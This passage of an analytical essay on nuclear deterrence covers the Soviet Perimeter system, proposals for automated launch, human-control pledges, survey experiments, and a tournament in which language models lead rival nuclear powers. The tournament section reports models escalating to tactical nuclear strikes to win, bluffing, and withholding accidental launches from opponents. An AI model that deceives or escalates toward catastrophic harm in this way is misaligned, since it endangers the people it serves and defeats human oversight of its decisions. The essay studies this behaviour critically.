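| Sensors check for explosions and lost contact | Interviews with designers and officers | The Soviets designed this; whether they installed all of it is disputed |
| The system can launch with no human decision after activation | Korobushin and some others, against Surikov and Danilevich | Probably a rejected design |
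| Some form of the system still works | Statements by Russian generals | Likely, but nobody outside can check |
| It now uses AI | Media reports | Rumour |

The evidence about its present status is just as patchy. Colonel Mikhail Timoshenko wrote in a Russian newspaper that Perimeter came off combat duty in June 1995. But the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces said in 2011 that it was operating, and in 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of their main staff, said that it was functioning and "even improved". Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates Timoshenko's and Yesin's remarks and notes that Yesin did not mention sensors or explain how anyone would activate the system. Yesin also admitted that Russia could launch only the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

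### Herman Kahn's doomsday machine

Newspapers often call Perimeter a doomsday machine, a term that the American strategist Herman Kahn made famous in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, buried deep underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors around the United States would set it off, without any human decision, if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

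Sovietologist (2009), a blog on Soviet history, traces the idea of a doomsday machine to the physicist Leo Szilard. It argues that even a fully automatic Dead Hand would not have been one, because it would only have fired ordinary missiles at an enemy. Perimeter also stays off in peacetime, whereas Kahn's machine would always be ready. In the version the Soviets probably built, someone in the bunker still has to act.

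Kahn thought his machine would be an excellent deterrent by most standards because it would be frightening, inescapable and easy for an enemy to understand. He still rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. Like Schelling's watchdog, the machine could deter attackers despite some risk of harming the innocent, but a single accident could kill everyone.

### Two reasons to guarantee a reply

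One purpose of such a system is to convince an enemy that it cannot escape retaliation. Unlike the calm defender in the first section, who could retaliate but was unwilling to, a government that has lost its leaders may be willing but unable. Suppose the leaders would certainly retaliate if they could, but a surprise attack has a 95% chance of killing them or cutting them off. The chance of retaliation is then 5%, below the 10% needed to deter the challenger in the running example. If Perimeter would work in 80% of the cases where the leaders are lost, the chance rises to 5% + 0.95 × 80%, or 81%.

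Like the calm defender, the officers in the bunker may be unwilling to launch, because launching would not save their country. Thompson notes that soldiers are trained to follow checklists, yet when he asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." If the officers have only an even chance of launching, the probability of retaliation falls from 81% to 43%, which is still ample. The fully automatic version would remove the doubt about the officers, but also their power to stop a mistake.

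Perimeter's other purpose is to let leaders wait. Korobushin said that Soviet satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so a leader had perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to believe the warning. If he waited too long, he might lose the chance to respond. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, identifies a false alarm, or a misreading of early-warning data, as a serious danger for both Russia and the United States.

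Suppose a leader thinks that launching on a false alarm would cost 100 units, while failing to answer a real attack would cost 25. Ignoring any enemy missiles his own launch might destroy, he should launch if p, the probability that the attack is real, satisfies

25p > 100(1 − p),

which is true when p exceeds 80%. If Perimeter has an 80% chance of retaliating for him after his death, waiting risks only a fifth of the 25 units. The inequality becomes 5p > 100(1 − p), and the threshold rises to about 95%. A leader who is 90% sure that missiles are coming would launch without Perimeter and wait with it.

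This benefit depends on the leader caring about revenge, because someone who saw no value in retaliating would never launch on a doubtful warning anyway. Alexander Zheleznyakov, whom Thompson also interviewed, said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads", a remark Warfare Sims' *Perimeter, again* quotes from Thompson's article. The guarantee of revenge after their deaths was supposed to stop angry or frightened leaders from starting a war.

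Perimeter may have made waiting less frightening, but the Soviet Union kept preparing to launch quickly. Korobushin said that his main task was to build a force that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches, with missiles ready in 60 seconds. Blair (2014) reports that the Soviets adopted launch-on-warning as well as building Dead Hand.

### A deterrent that nobody announced

The first purpose requires the enemy to know about the system. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to announce it before an American bomber attacks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in the film. The line also fits Perimeter, which the Soviet Union kept secret until its own collapse. Even James Woolsey, a former CIA director, was surprised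 when Thompson described the system to him. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quotes his reply: "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

Perimeter could have deterred an attack without being fully disclosed. In the example above, an attacker who thought there was a 7% chance that Perimeter existed would put the probability of retaliation at about 10.3%, just enough to deter. A few hints to foreign diplomats might have been a more effective deterrent than the 1984 test, which American intelligence saw but did not understand, much as the Soviets noticed Nixon's secret alert without knowing what he wanted.

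The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's three explanations for the secrecy: the Soviets were secretive by habit, they feared that the Americans would disable the system if they knew about it, and they had built it partly to deter themselves. The third explains why a secret system could still be useful, since only Soviet leaders needed to know about it. But it does not explain why they kept it secret, because announcing it would also have deterred the Americans without making Soviet leaders any less willing to wait.

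Fear of sabotage is a better reason for secrecy. If disclosure would let the Americans reduce Perimeter's reliability from 80% to 5%, the chance of retaliation in the example would drop to less than 10%, so announcing the system would defeat the purpose. A government can try to reveal that a system exists while hiding its location and codes, but the enemy then has to take the claim on trust. Commitments written into software have a similar problem.

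Korobushin's interview suggests a simpler explanation, that officers thought of Perimeter as equipment for fighting a war and so had little reason to advertise it. Asked whether Soviet strategists used the concept of deterrence, he said that perhaps the leadership did, but the military had based its calculations on launching while enemy missiles were still in the air.

Successive American presidents secretly gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch nuclear weapons if they lost contact with the national leadership. Blair describes top-secret documents, since declassified, that set out the terms. He regards this arrangement as the American counterpart of Perimeter, relying more on people and less on machinery. He thinks the Soviet leadership would not give its generals that authority because its political culture demanded control from the top. But if Thompson's account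 is right, Perimeter did something similar, except that the officers received their authority only after the machine had registered an attack and lost contact with Moscow.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States should build an automated system of its own. They reasoned that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles give less warning than older missiles, and that the American command system was designed for slower attacks. A president might have only a few minutes to confirm the warning, choose a response and send the order. They considered other remedies, including better warning and more robust retaliatory forces, but doubted these would be enough. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct American forces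 according to responses the president had chosen beforehand.

Perimeter's sensors look for nuclear explosions, whereas a system meant to give a president more time has to act on signs that missiles are coming. Suppose that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and the warning sensors wrongly report one every 100 years. Then ten of every eleven warnings are false. If the system also waits for a second, independent sign that appears by mistake in only one false alarm out of 1,000, it is triggered falsely once in 100,000 years, and 99% of its triggers come from real attacks. Waiting for explosions provides such a sign, but it gives up the speed that Lowther and McGiffin wanted.

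The case for automation is still serious. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, connects it to a "little black box" that Schelling imagined, a device that responds automatically. The other side cannot hope to talk its owner out of the response. The more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing its opponent's nerve. Johnson adds that backing down from a risk that neither side controls may be less humiliating than losing a test of wills.

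He objects that an enemy or a third party could feed the device false data or imitate an attack, and that once activated it would pursue goals nobody could change. He also argues that the ethics of war requires a proper authority to make the decision to fight, and that a machine cannot meet this requirement. A more practical problem for an AI version is that engineers would have to train and test it on simulations, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack on the United States.

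Luke O'Brien rejected the proposal in the same magazine, War on the Rocks. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in September 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI. The United States also has missile submarines at sea that an attacker would struggle to find. They could still respond after a president had taken time to think, if somebody survived to give the order and could reach them. Secure communications and a clear line of succession are therefore the obvious alternatives to an automated launch.

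Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that autonomy may make a threat more credible if it is visible to the other side. But it undermines reassurance if nobody can easily reverse the machine's decision, or if the other side is unsure whether anyone can. Survey experiments have begun to measure which effect is stronger.

### Medvedev's reminder to Trump

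In the summer of 2025 Donald Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to end its war in Ukraine or face new economic penalties. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and deputy chairman of its Security Council, replied on 31 July with a post that reminded Trump how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. On 1 August Trump announced on Truth Social that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions". He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered.

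The exchange gave Perimeter the publicity it had lacked in the 1980s, but invoking the system made little sense as deterrence. An automatic reply to a nuclear attack can deter only a nuclear attack, and Trump was threatening tariffs and sanctions. Medvedev was using the system's name as a general threat. He did not describe its condition or claim that anyone had switched it on, so his post is poor evidence that it works. Trump's reply was no more precise. American submarines with nuclear missiles are always on patrol, and moving two more would have added little to a threat Russia already believed.

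### Promises to keep a human in control

Governments have begun to promise that people will control nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using them. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. Russia, which developed Perimeter, joined neither the 2022 commitment nor the Lima statement.

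Johnson wrote in 2023 that nuclear powers agreed, "for now, at least", that the danger of an accidental war outweighed any benefit of automating retaliation. But they may not agree on what they have promised, since a year after the Lima meeting Lonergan observed that the United States and China had struggled to reach a shared understanding of human control over AI-enabled weapons.

A fully automatic Perimeter would break a promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The version with duty officers might not, because a person still has to launch. A president who chose responses in advance for a machine to carry out, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed, could also say that a human had made the decision. The American commitment seems to exclude this, since it covers carrying out the decision as well as making it, but the shorter Lima statement is more open to interpretation.

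Such a promise gives up one way of making a threat credible. If an enemy believes it, deterring a decapitating attack depends on surviving commanders who can launch and, as in Frank's argument about a first strike, on the enemy believing that they would want revenge. In return, the enemy has less reason to fear that a faulty sensor will start a war, and so less reason to strike first in a crisis. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a government has kept such a promise. A state that secretly built an automatic system would still face all of the system's risks while losing most of its deterrent value.

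## Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system's history cannot show how a government would respond to an automated nuclear threat it knew about. Joshua Schwartz, who had earlier tested the madman strategy in survey experiments, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to find out by describing such a threat to British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs). *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), a preprint, reports three experiments. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), a shorter account in the journal *International Organization*, reports the same main results.

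The researchers expected automation to make nuclear threats more believable. A leader who threatens in public, or lets junior officers launch, still relies on a person to do something nearly suicidal. A computer will launch automatically unless its programmers make it take the consequences into account.

### The invasion of Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, with Russia controlling much of the country's east but not Kyiv. Vladimir Putin is still in power and has a large nuclear arsenal. Russia invades Estonia, which its NATO allies have promised to defend. Britain would probably play a large part in any response, since it leads the NATO force deployed there.

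Putin then warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In the ambiguous version, he says only that Russia's radar and satellites could detect such an attack, and does not mention nuclear weapons. In the two explicit versions, he says that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. Putin makes the final decision in one of these, while in the other an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both explicit versions add that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and the automated version adds that the system is switched on.

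Schwartz and Horowitz had Putin threaten to use "at least one" nuclear weapon because they thought a threat of all-out attack might be hard to believe from anyone. They compare the scenario to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India did not, and sceptics cite the war as evidence that nuclear threats rarely help an aggressor.

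The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the British public. Everyone answered questions about the ambiguous threat, then read one of the explicit threats, chosen at random. The second survey, in February 2024, had about 1,060 respondents. It dropped the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because Schwartz and Horowitz thought the original wording might have exaggerated the effect of automation. In October 2024 they gave the softer wording to 117 MPs. Because there were so few, each MP read all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order.

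In the main questions, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which measures credibility, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO stayed behind the line. They also said how far they would support Britain joining its allies in using missiles or strike aircraft despite the threat.

### What automation changed

Making the threat explicit had a large effect by itself. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the ambiguous threat, compared with 56% for the explicit threats. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. The table compares the two explicit threats.

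| Effect of automation, compared with Putin deciding | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1%, against 38.5% (not significant) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO complies | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2%, against 26.3% (not significant) |

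In the 2023 survey, 20% of respondents who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled threat. Even so, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported defying Putin under either explicit threat.

The 2024 survey used softer wording, and automation still made the threat more credible. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a gain of over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens, apparently from that survey. But the 2024 survey found no significant change in willingness to defy the threat. Only the 2023 survey, which used stronger wording, found that automation made the threat both more credible and more effective.

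The MPs' results are the most surprising, because automation made them more cautious without making the threat more credible to them. The small sample alone does not explain why credibility didn't rise. The survey detected a rise of about four points between the ambiguous and explicit threats, so it would very probably have detected a gain of 12 points. The wording doesn't explain it either, since the public had read the same wording eight months earlier. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better and believe in it more, although they admit that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert.

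The finding that MPs are more cautious is less secure. A difference of nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is ten or eleven people. On the full seven-point scale of support and opposition, the average shifted by only 0.18 points, though both differences are statistically significant.

### Whether complying was any safer

Automation made the public more afraid both of defying Putin and of complying with him. Schwartz and Horowitz do not weigh these two results against each other, but we can do so with the deterrence threshold from the first section, which is 10% plus 0.9 times the risk of accidental punishment.

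In the 2023 survey, automation raised the perceived accident risk by about 13 points, so it raised the probability needed to deter by 0.9 × 13, or 11.7 points. The perceived probability of retaliation rose by 12.3 points. The net gain is therefore

12.3 − 0.9 × 13 = 0.6 points,

which is almost nothing.

This result depends on the payoffs. If a respondent would accept a 50% risk of disaster rather than abandon Estonia, even if abandoning it carried no risk, the accident risk gets half weight and the net gain is 5.8 points. If she keeps the original payoffs but expects an accidental launch to do half as much damage as a deliberate one, the net gain is about 6.5 points. In either case, roughly half of the apparent gain in credibility disappears.

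Automation slightly reduced the benefit MPs saw in complying. On average, they estimated that backing down would cut the risk of Russian nuclear use from 38.5% to 26.3% (12.2 points) when Putin was in control, and from 39.1% to 28.2% (10.9 points) when the computer was. The difference is too small to mean much, but it gives MPs no reason to be more willing to back down when the computer is in control.

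These estimates also help explain why so many people supported defying a threat they thought Russia might well carry out. An MP who sees a 38.5% chance of punishment if she defies Putin and a 26.3% chance if she complies should defy him if her critical risk is above about 17%. If she thinks compliance is completely safe, she should defy him only if her critical risk is above 38.5%.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could make the target more likely to back down. This makes sense if backing down ends the danger, for example if Russia then switches the system off. But in the scenario, Russia would still be occupying Estonia and would have a reason to leave the system on. Schwartz and Horowitz also asked respondents about the risk of an accident when NATO does not cross the line, so those who rated it high did not think complying would make them safe.

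Perhaps respondents did not think about accidents when deciding whether to defy Putin. If so, the gain in credibility could explain part of the public's caution in 2023. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that it accounts for just over a quarter of automation's effect on support for defying the threat. It cannot explain the caution of the MPs, who did not find the automated threat more credible.

### Uncertainty or a good excuse

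Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The first is that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer as they might with Putin. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God even if he probably does not exist, because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. Similarly, the losses from backing down over Estonia are limited, while a nuclear war could be an almost unlimited disaster.

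Uncertainty alone would not change the decision of an MP who goes by average outcomes. If she thinks the chance of a launch is equally likely to be 9% or 69%, she should act as if she were sure it was 39%. Uncertainty could matter if she also disliked unknown odds, as many people do, but the surveys asked only for a single percentage, which does not show how confident respondents were.

Pascal's wager fits the evidence badly. If nuclear war were an infinite loss, all the MPs should have backed down even under the ambiguous threat, which they thought had a 34.3% chance of ending in nuclear use. Backing down also carried a risk of nuclear war, so the same reasoning counts against both choices. The argument about reasoning with Putin fits badly too, because MPs who hoped to talk him out of launching should have thought his threat less likely to be carried out than the computer's, and on average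 they did not.

The second explanation is that an automated threat gives politicians a better excuse to back down. Earlier work by Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that leaders can justify backing down by pointing to new information, and an unprecedented launch system would count as new information. This explanation fits the results better because it does not require MPs to think that automation makes war more likely. MPs would also need the excuse, since more than four in ten members of the public supported defying Putin.

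However, an excuse helps only those who already want to back down, and there is no direct evidence that MPs were thinking about their voters. A later experiment could test this by telling some MPs that the public would never learn the system was automated. If the excuse matters, their extra caution should disappear.

Both explanations depend on the technology being new. Once several countries had automated launch systems, MPs might feel more confident in their estimates, and voters might be less impressed by the excuse. A government that copied the tactic later could gain less than the first one.

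### What the threatener loses

Explicit nuclear threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the ambiguous threat, they made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, made people more willing to raise defence spending significantly, and reduced support for giving up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not add significantly to any of these effects. Schwartz and Horowitz think explicit nuclear threats may have already pushed opinion close to its limit, so automation could not alarm Britons much more.

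How much an automated threat alienates the British public therefore depends on what the leader would otherwise have done. If he has already explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons, letting a computer decide would alienate the public only slightly more. But leaders usually avoid explicit threats, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, and a leader who goes straight from an ambiguous threat to an automated one would face the full backlash. He would also gain more, since MPs' support for defying Putin was 13.3 points lower under the automated threat than under the ambiguous one.

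These harms would come slowly, because a larger defence budget takes years to produce weapons, while a leader in a crisis may need an opponent to back down this week. Automation could therefore be tempting even if it damaged the leader's country in the long run.

Rivals might also respond by building similar systems. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, in which support for building AI-enabled weapons rose to 53% when respondents imagined another country developing them. Strong support rose 13 points to 25%. The question covered AI weapons in general, and Americans may feel differently about automating a nuclear launch.

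Accidents may be the largest drawback of automated threats, and the surveys measured only how likely people believed them to be. If the public were right that automation adds 13 percentage points to the risk, the defender in the worked example would lose 13 units on average by automating its threat, even if the challenger complied. That is almost two-thirds of what it would lose by letting the challenge pass. The MPs estimated that automation adds only about two points, perhaps because they trusted a government to test such a system before using it.

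The target of a threat can also make commitments. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest, while acknowledging the risk of escalation, that governments could weaken nuclear threats by stating publicly that they will not give way. Such a statement might persuade Putin to back down from a threat he controls, but against a machine that nobody can stop, it could leave both sides committed to a conflict.

### From the survey to a crisis

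Nobody in the surveys faced any danger. In a real crisis, MPs would have intelligence briefings, pressure from allies and party leaders, and perhaps some time to negotiate. The MPs' survey answers are better evidence of their first reaction than of how they would vote. The answers are still more useful than public opinion alone, because ministers may need Parliament's support.

Both groups also learned from intelligence agencies that the automated system existed and was switched on, which a real government would find hard to establish. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a reasonable chance that the system exists might be enough to make a government consider backing down. This is plausible, but the surveys did not test it because they did not vary how sure respondents could be that the system existed.

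Suppose the British government thought there was an even chance that Putin was bluffing about the machine and still controlled the weapons himself. The 12.3-point gain in credibility would fall to about 6 points, and might disappear if the suspected bluff also made his other threats less believable. It is difficult to check whether such a system is really on, and a government that could gain from having one could also gain from pretending to have one.

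The results may be specific to Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to defend Estonia. Poorer or more distant countries might give in more easily, while Estonia's neighbours might resist more strongly. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that earlier experiments on autonomous weapons relied almost entirely on American respondents, so researchers know little about how attitudes differ between countries. Russia has made nuclear threats before and inherited Perimeter, so respondents might find the same announcement from France much harder to believe.

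The AI in these surveys launches nuclear weapons when a sensor detects missiles or aircraft. It does not judge whether retaliation is worthwhile, so it resembles the calm defender who has irreversibly committed to retaliating. If respondents had read that the AI would weigh the consequences before launching, they might have concluded that it would back down.

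## Language models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

The machine in those surveys launches automatically, but a government might instead use an AI system that weighs each move as a crisis unfolds. The obvious candidate is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is not clear that anyone would take its threats seriously. If a government puts soldiers in the path of an attack, an enemy may expect it to avenge their deaths, so a government that sends machines instead, or lets a machine decide, may look less determined.

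Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) at RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame to study how autonomous military systems might affect deterrence. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, they point out that deterrence has largely depended on people trying to understand other people, and that machines complicate this. They recommended evaluating whether new systems would make a conflict escalate, and running more wargames at the strategic level.

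Kenneth Payne's essay *AI Arms and Influence* uses a self-driving car to illustrate the problem. Pedestrians who are sure the car will stop can step out in front of it whenever they like. Jaguar Land Rover gave a concept car cartoon-like eyes that follow people at a crossing, and Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, thinks the eyes work by making pedestrians less sure it will stop. Without the eyes, the car is like the calm defender, whose threat fails because everyone expects it to give way.

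He also imagined two military machines facing each other, each free to escalate without its owner's consent. The owners might be terrified, but he could not say when either machine would back down, because machines "aren't intimidated, or fearful in the same way we are".

### How the tournament worked

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. Payne writes of the models' personalities, and the games are hard to describe without saying that a model expected or chose something. Such words refer here to patterns in the text the models produced.

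The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), and State Beta had a much larger army. On each turn a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's announcements and actions afterwards.

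The models chose from 30 actions, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each action had a hidden number, such as 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, 850 for threatening major cities, and 1000 for all-out nuclear war.

After each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had chosen the higher action, in proportion to the gap. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns, depending on the scenario, and the side with more territory won.

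The table leaves out games between copies of the same model from the won–lost column.

| Model and type of game | Won–lost | Average action | Share of opponents' ratings that called its resolve "highly credible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, open-ended | 6–0 | 187 | 46% |
| Claude, deadline | 2–4 | 198 | 47% |
| GPT-5.2, open-ended | 0–4 | 78 | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, deadline | 6–2 | 200 | 67% |
| Gemini, open-ended | 1–3 | 183 | 31% |
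| Gemini, deadline | 3–5 | 180 | 23% |

### GPT-5.2's restraint

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Across the tournament, it also issued 241 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to back them up. In one game, it promised "appropriate measures" if Claude used nuclear weapons. Claude used one on that same turn, while GPT-5.2 went no further than nuclear signalling. In its notes, Claude described that turn as the moment to break GPT-5.2's resolve.

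Payne concludes that GPT-5.2 had the wrong kind of credibility, and argues that opponents escalated because they trusted it not to retaliate. Over the whole tournament, opponents rated its resolve highly credible in 51% of their ratings, a larger share than for either rival, yet it lost all four open-ended games against them.

The 51% is an average over two very different kinds of game. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's rating was 43%, slightly below Claude's. GPT-5.2 ranked first overall because its rating rose to 67% in the deadline games, where it fought. The rating measures whether a player follows through on its stated objectives, which differs from what deterrence theorists mean by credibility. A player who promises to avoid war and does so can earn a high rating even if nobody believes its threats.

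GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. In one scenario the two states competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a tactical nuclear strike, and won. In another game it announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it announced and carried out a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, though Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional effort.

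GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games without deterring anyone. Its opponents predicted restraint until it struck, so they had no reason to stop beforehand. Its willingness to retaliate, like the Soviet Perimeter system, could not influence an opponent who did not know about it.

### Gemini's unpredictability and Claude's understatement

Gemini's actions matched its announcements half the time, compared with 72% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2. It described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns and wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait", an approach much like the one Nixon had planned. It did more than it had announced on 24% of turns and less on 26%, so an opponent could not count on it to carry out a threat or to hold back if the opponent complied.

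Gemini won only four of its 12 games against rivals, but this may be because it misjudged its opponents, not because its unpredictability failed to frighten them. Its forecasts were the least accurate, missing the opponent's action by 149 points on average, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 85 for Claude. In two deadline games, it dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once its actions reached nuclear levels, it usually went further than it had said, in 70% of cases in the middle range and 60% at the top. At the top it never did less than it announced, so its opponents could have treated those announcements as a minimum. Payne found that they failed to adapt, although they could see the record of recent turns.

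Opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's conditional threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's, a small difference given that Claude never bluffed at high stakes and GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats. The comparison includes only 34 threats from Claude, so a real difference could have gone undetected. But Claude also habitually went further than it had announced, which may have made its threats less effective by giving opponents little assurance that complying would be safe.

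### Why so few opponents backed down

Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, which begins with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of them. After tactical nuclear strikes, the figure was 18% in the body of the paper and 14% (four out of 28) in an appendix. Payne's essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026) gives 25% for tactical strikes, which seems to be a mistake. To tell whether nuclear actions had any effect, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves.

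No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded anything to the opponent. The mildest action they chose was returning their forces to their starting positions, which they did in 45 of about 650 choices.

The instructions partly explain this. In one scenario, players were told that backing down would make allies defect. In another, about regime survival, they were told that if they lost, their leaders would be executed or imprisoned and their nation would lose its independence. Suppose a player takes this literally and counts losing as −100, the same as nuclear disaster, and winning as +10. Its critical risk is (10 + 100)/(10 + 100), or 100%, so it should never give way, however credible the threat. Even if losing were only half as bad as nuclear disaster, its critical risk would be 60/110, or about 55%.

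The tournament's scoring also fit poorly with Schelling's theory, which applies when both sides want to avoid the same disaster. One side's territorial gains were the other's losses, and the rules counted mutual destruction only if both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A player could launch a nuclear strike, lose part of its forces and still win. Carrying out a nuclear threat could therefore be to a player's advantage, which removes much of the reason such threats are hard to believe in real life.

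The rules also penalized restraint. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's average action was 78 and Claude's was 187. A player that stays that far below its opponent loses territory every turn, regardless of its reputation. Claude's notes refer to GPT-5.2's record of backing down, so that reputation may have encouraged Claude to escalate, but GPT-5.2 could have lost the same games without it.

When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game ran for all 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, and the two sides finished only 0.48 points apart in territory. Most people would consider that an excellent result in a real crisis.

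### Deadlines, accidents and the leader of State Beta

Payne calls the contrast between games with and without deadlines a natural experiment, but he admits that he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the stories that came with them. The deadline scenarios were also more alarming. In one, both players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The scenario about regime survival included the line "all options must be considered". The best evidence that deadlines mattered is that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds, which did not enforce them, even when told that its survival depended on striking first.

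GPT-5.2 played only 12 games against rivals and won six. If those wins had fallen at random, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But its mix of opponents also differed between open-ended and deadline games. It played three of its four open-ended games against Claude, the strongest player in those conditions, and five of its eight deadline games against Gemini. Against Claude alone, it lost all three open-ended games and won all three with deadlines.

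An earlier study gives some independent support for the differences between models. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had language models make nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models kept cooperating with opponents who exploited them, and Claude was flexible. The models were older and the game was much simpler, but the pattern is similar.

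The tournament also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened this way, after it had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725) in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario in which players were urged to strike first. In the published order of play, the program calculated territory before adding accidents, so the accidents may not have decided who won, but they do affect any claim about how far GPT-5.2 was willing to go.

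Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Only the affected player was told that its action was unintended, and no model disclosed this to its opponent, although the instructions invited models to consider doing so. Opponents interpreted the accidents as signs of an aggressive character, much as Jervis argued that human leaders do, so the accidents could not work as threats that leave something to chance. GPT-5.2 did treat one of its own accidents as an opportunity, writing that Claude might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

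The instructions also shaped how Gemini played. They described the leader of State Beta as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated that phrase when it explained its strategy. Claude also wrote about its unpredictable reputation when it played Beta. But GPT-5.2 played both sides during the tournament and never presented unpredictability as a strategy, so the description cannot account for all of the difference between the models. Comparing Gemini's record as Alpha with its record as Beta would show how much of its madman strategy came from the description.

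### Was calm the problem?

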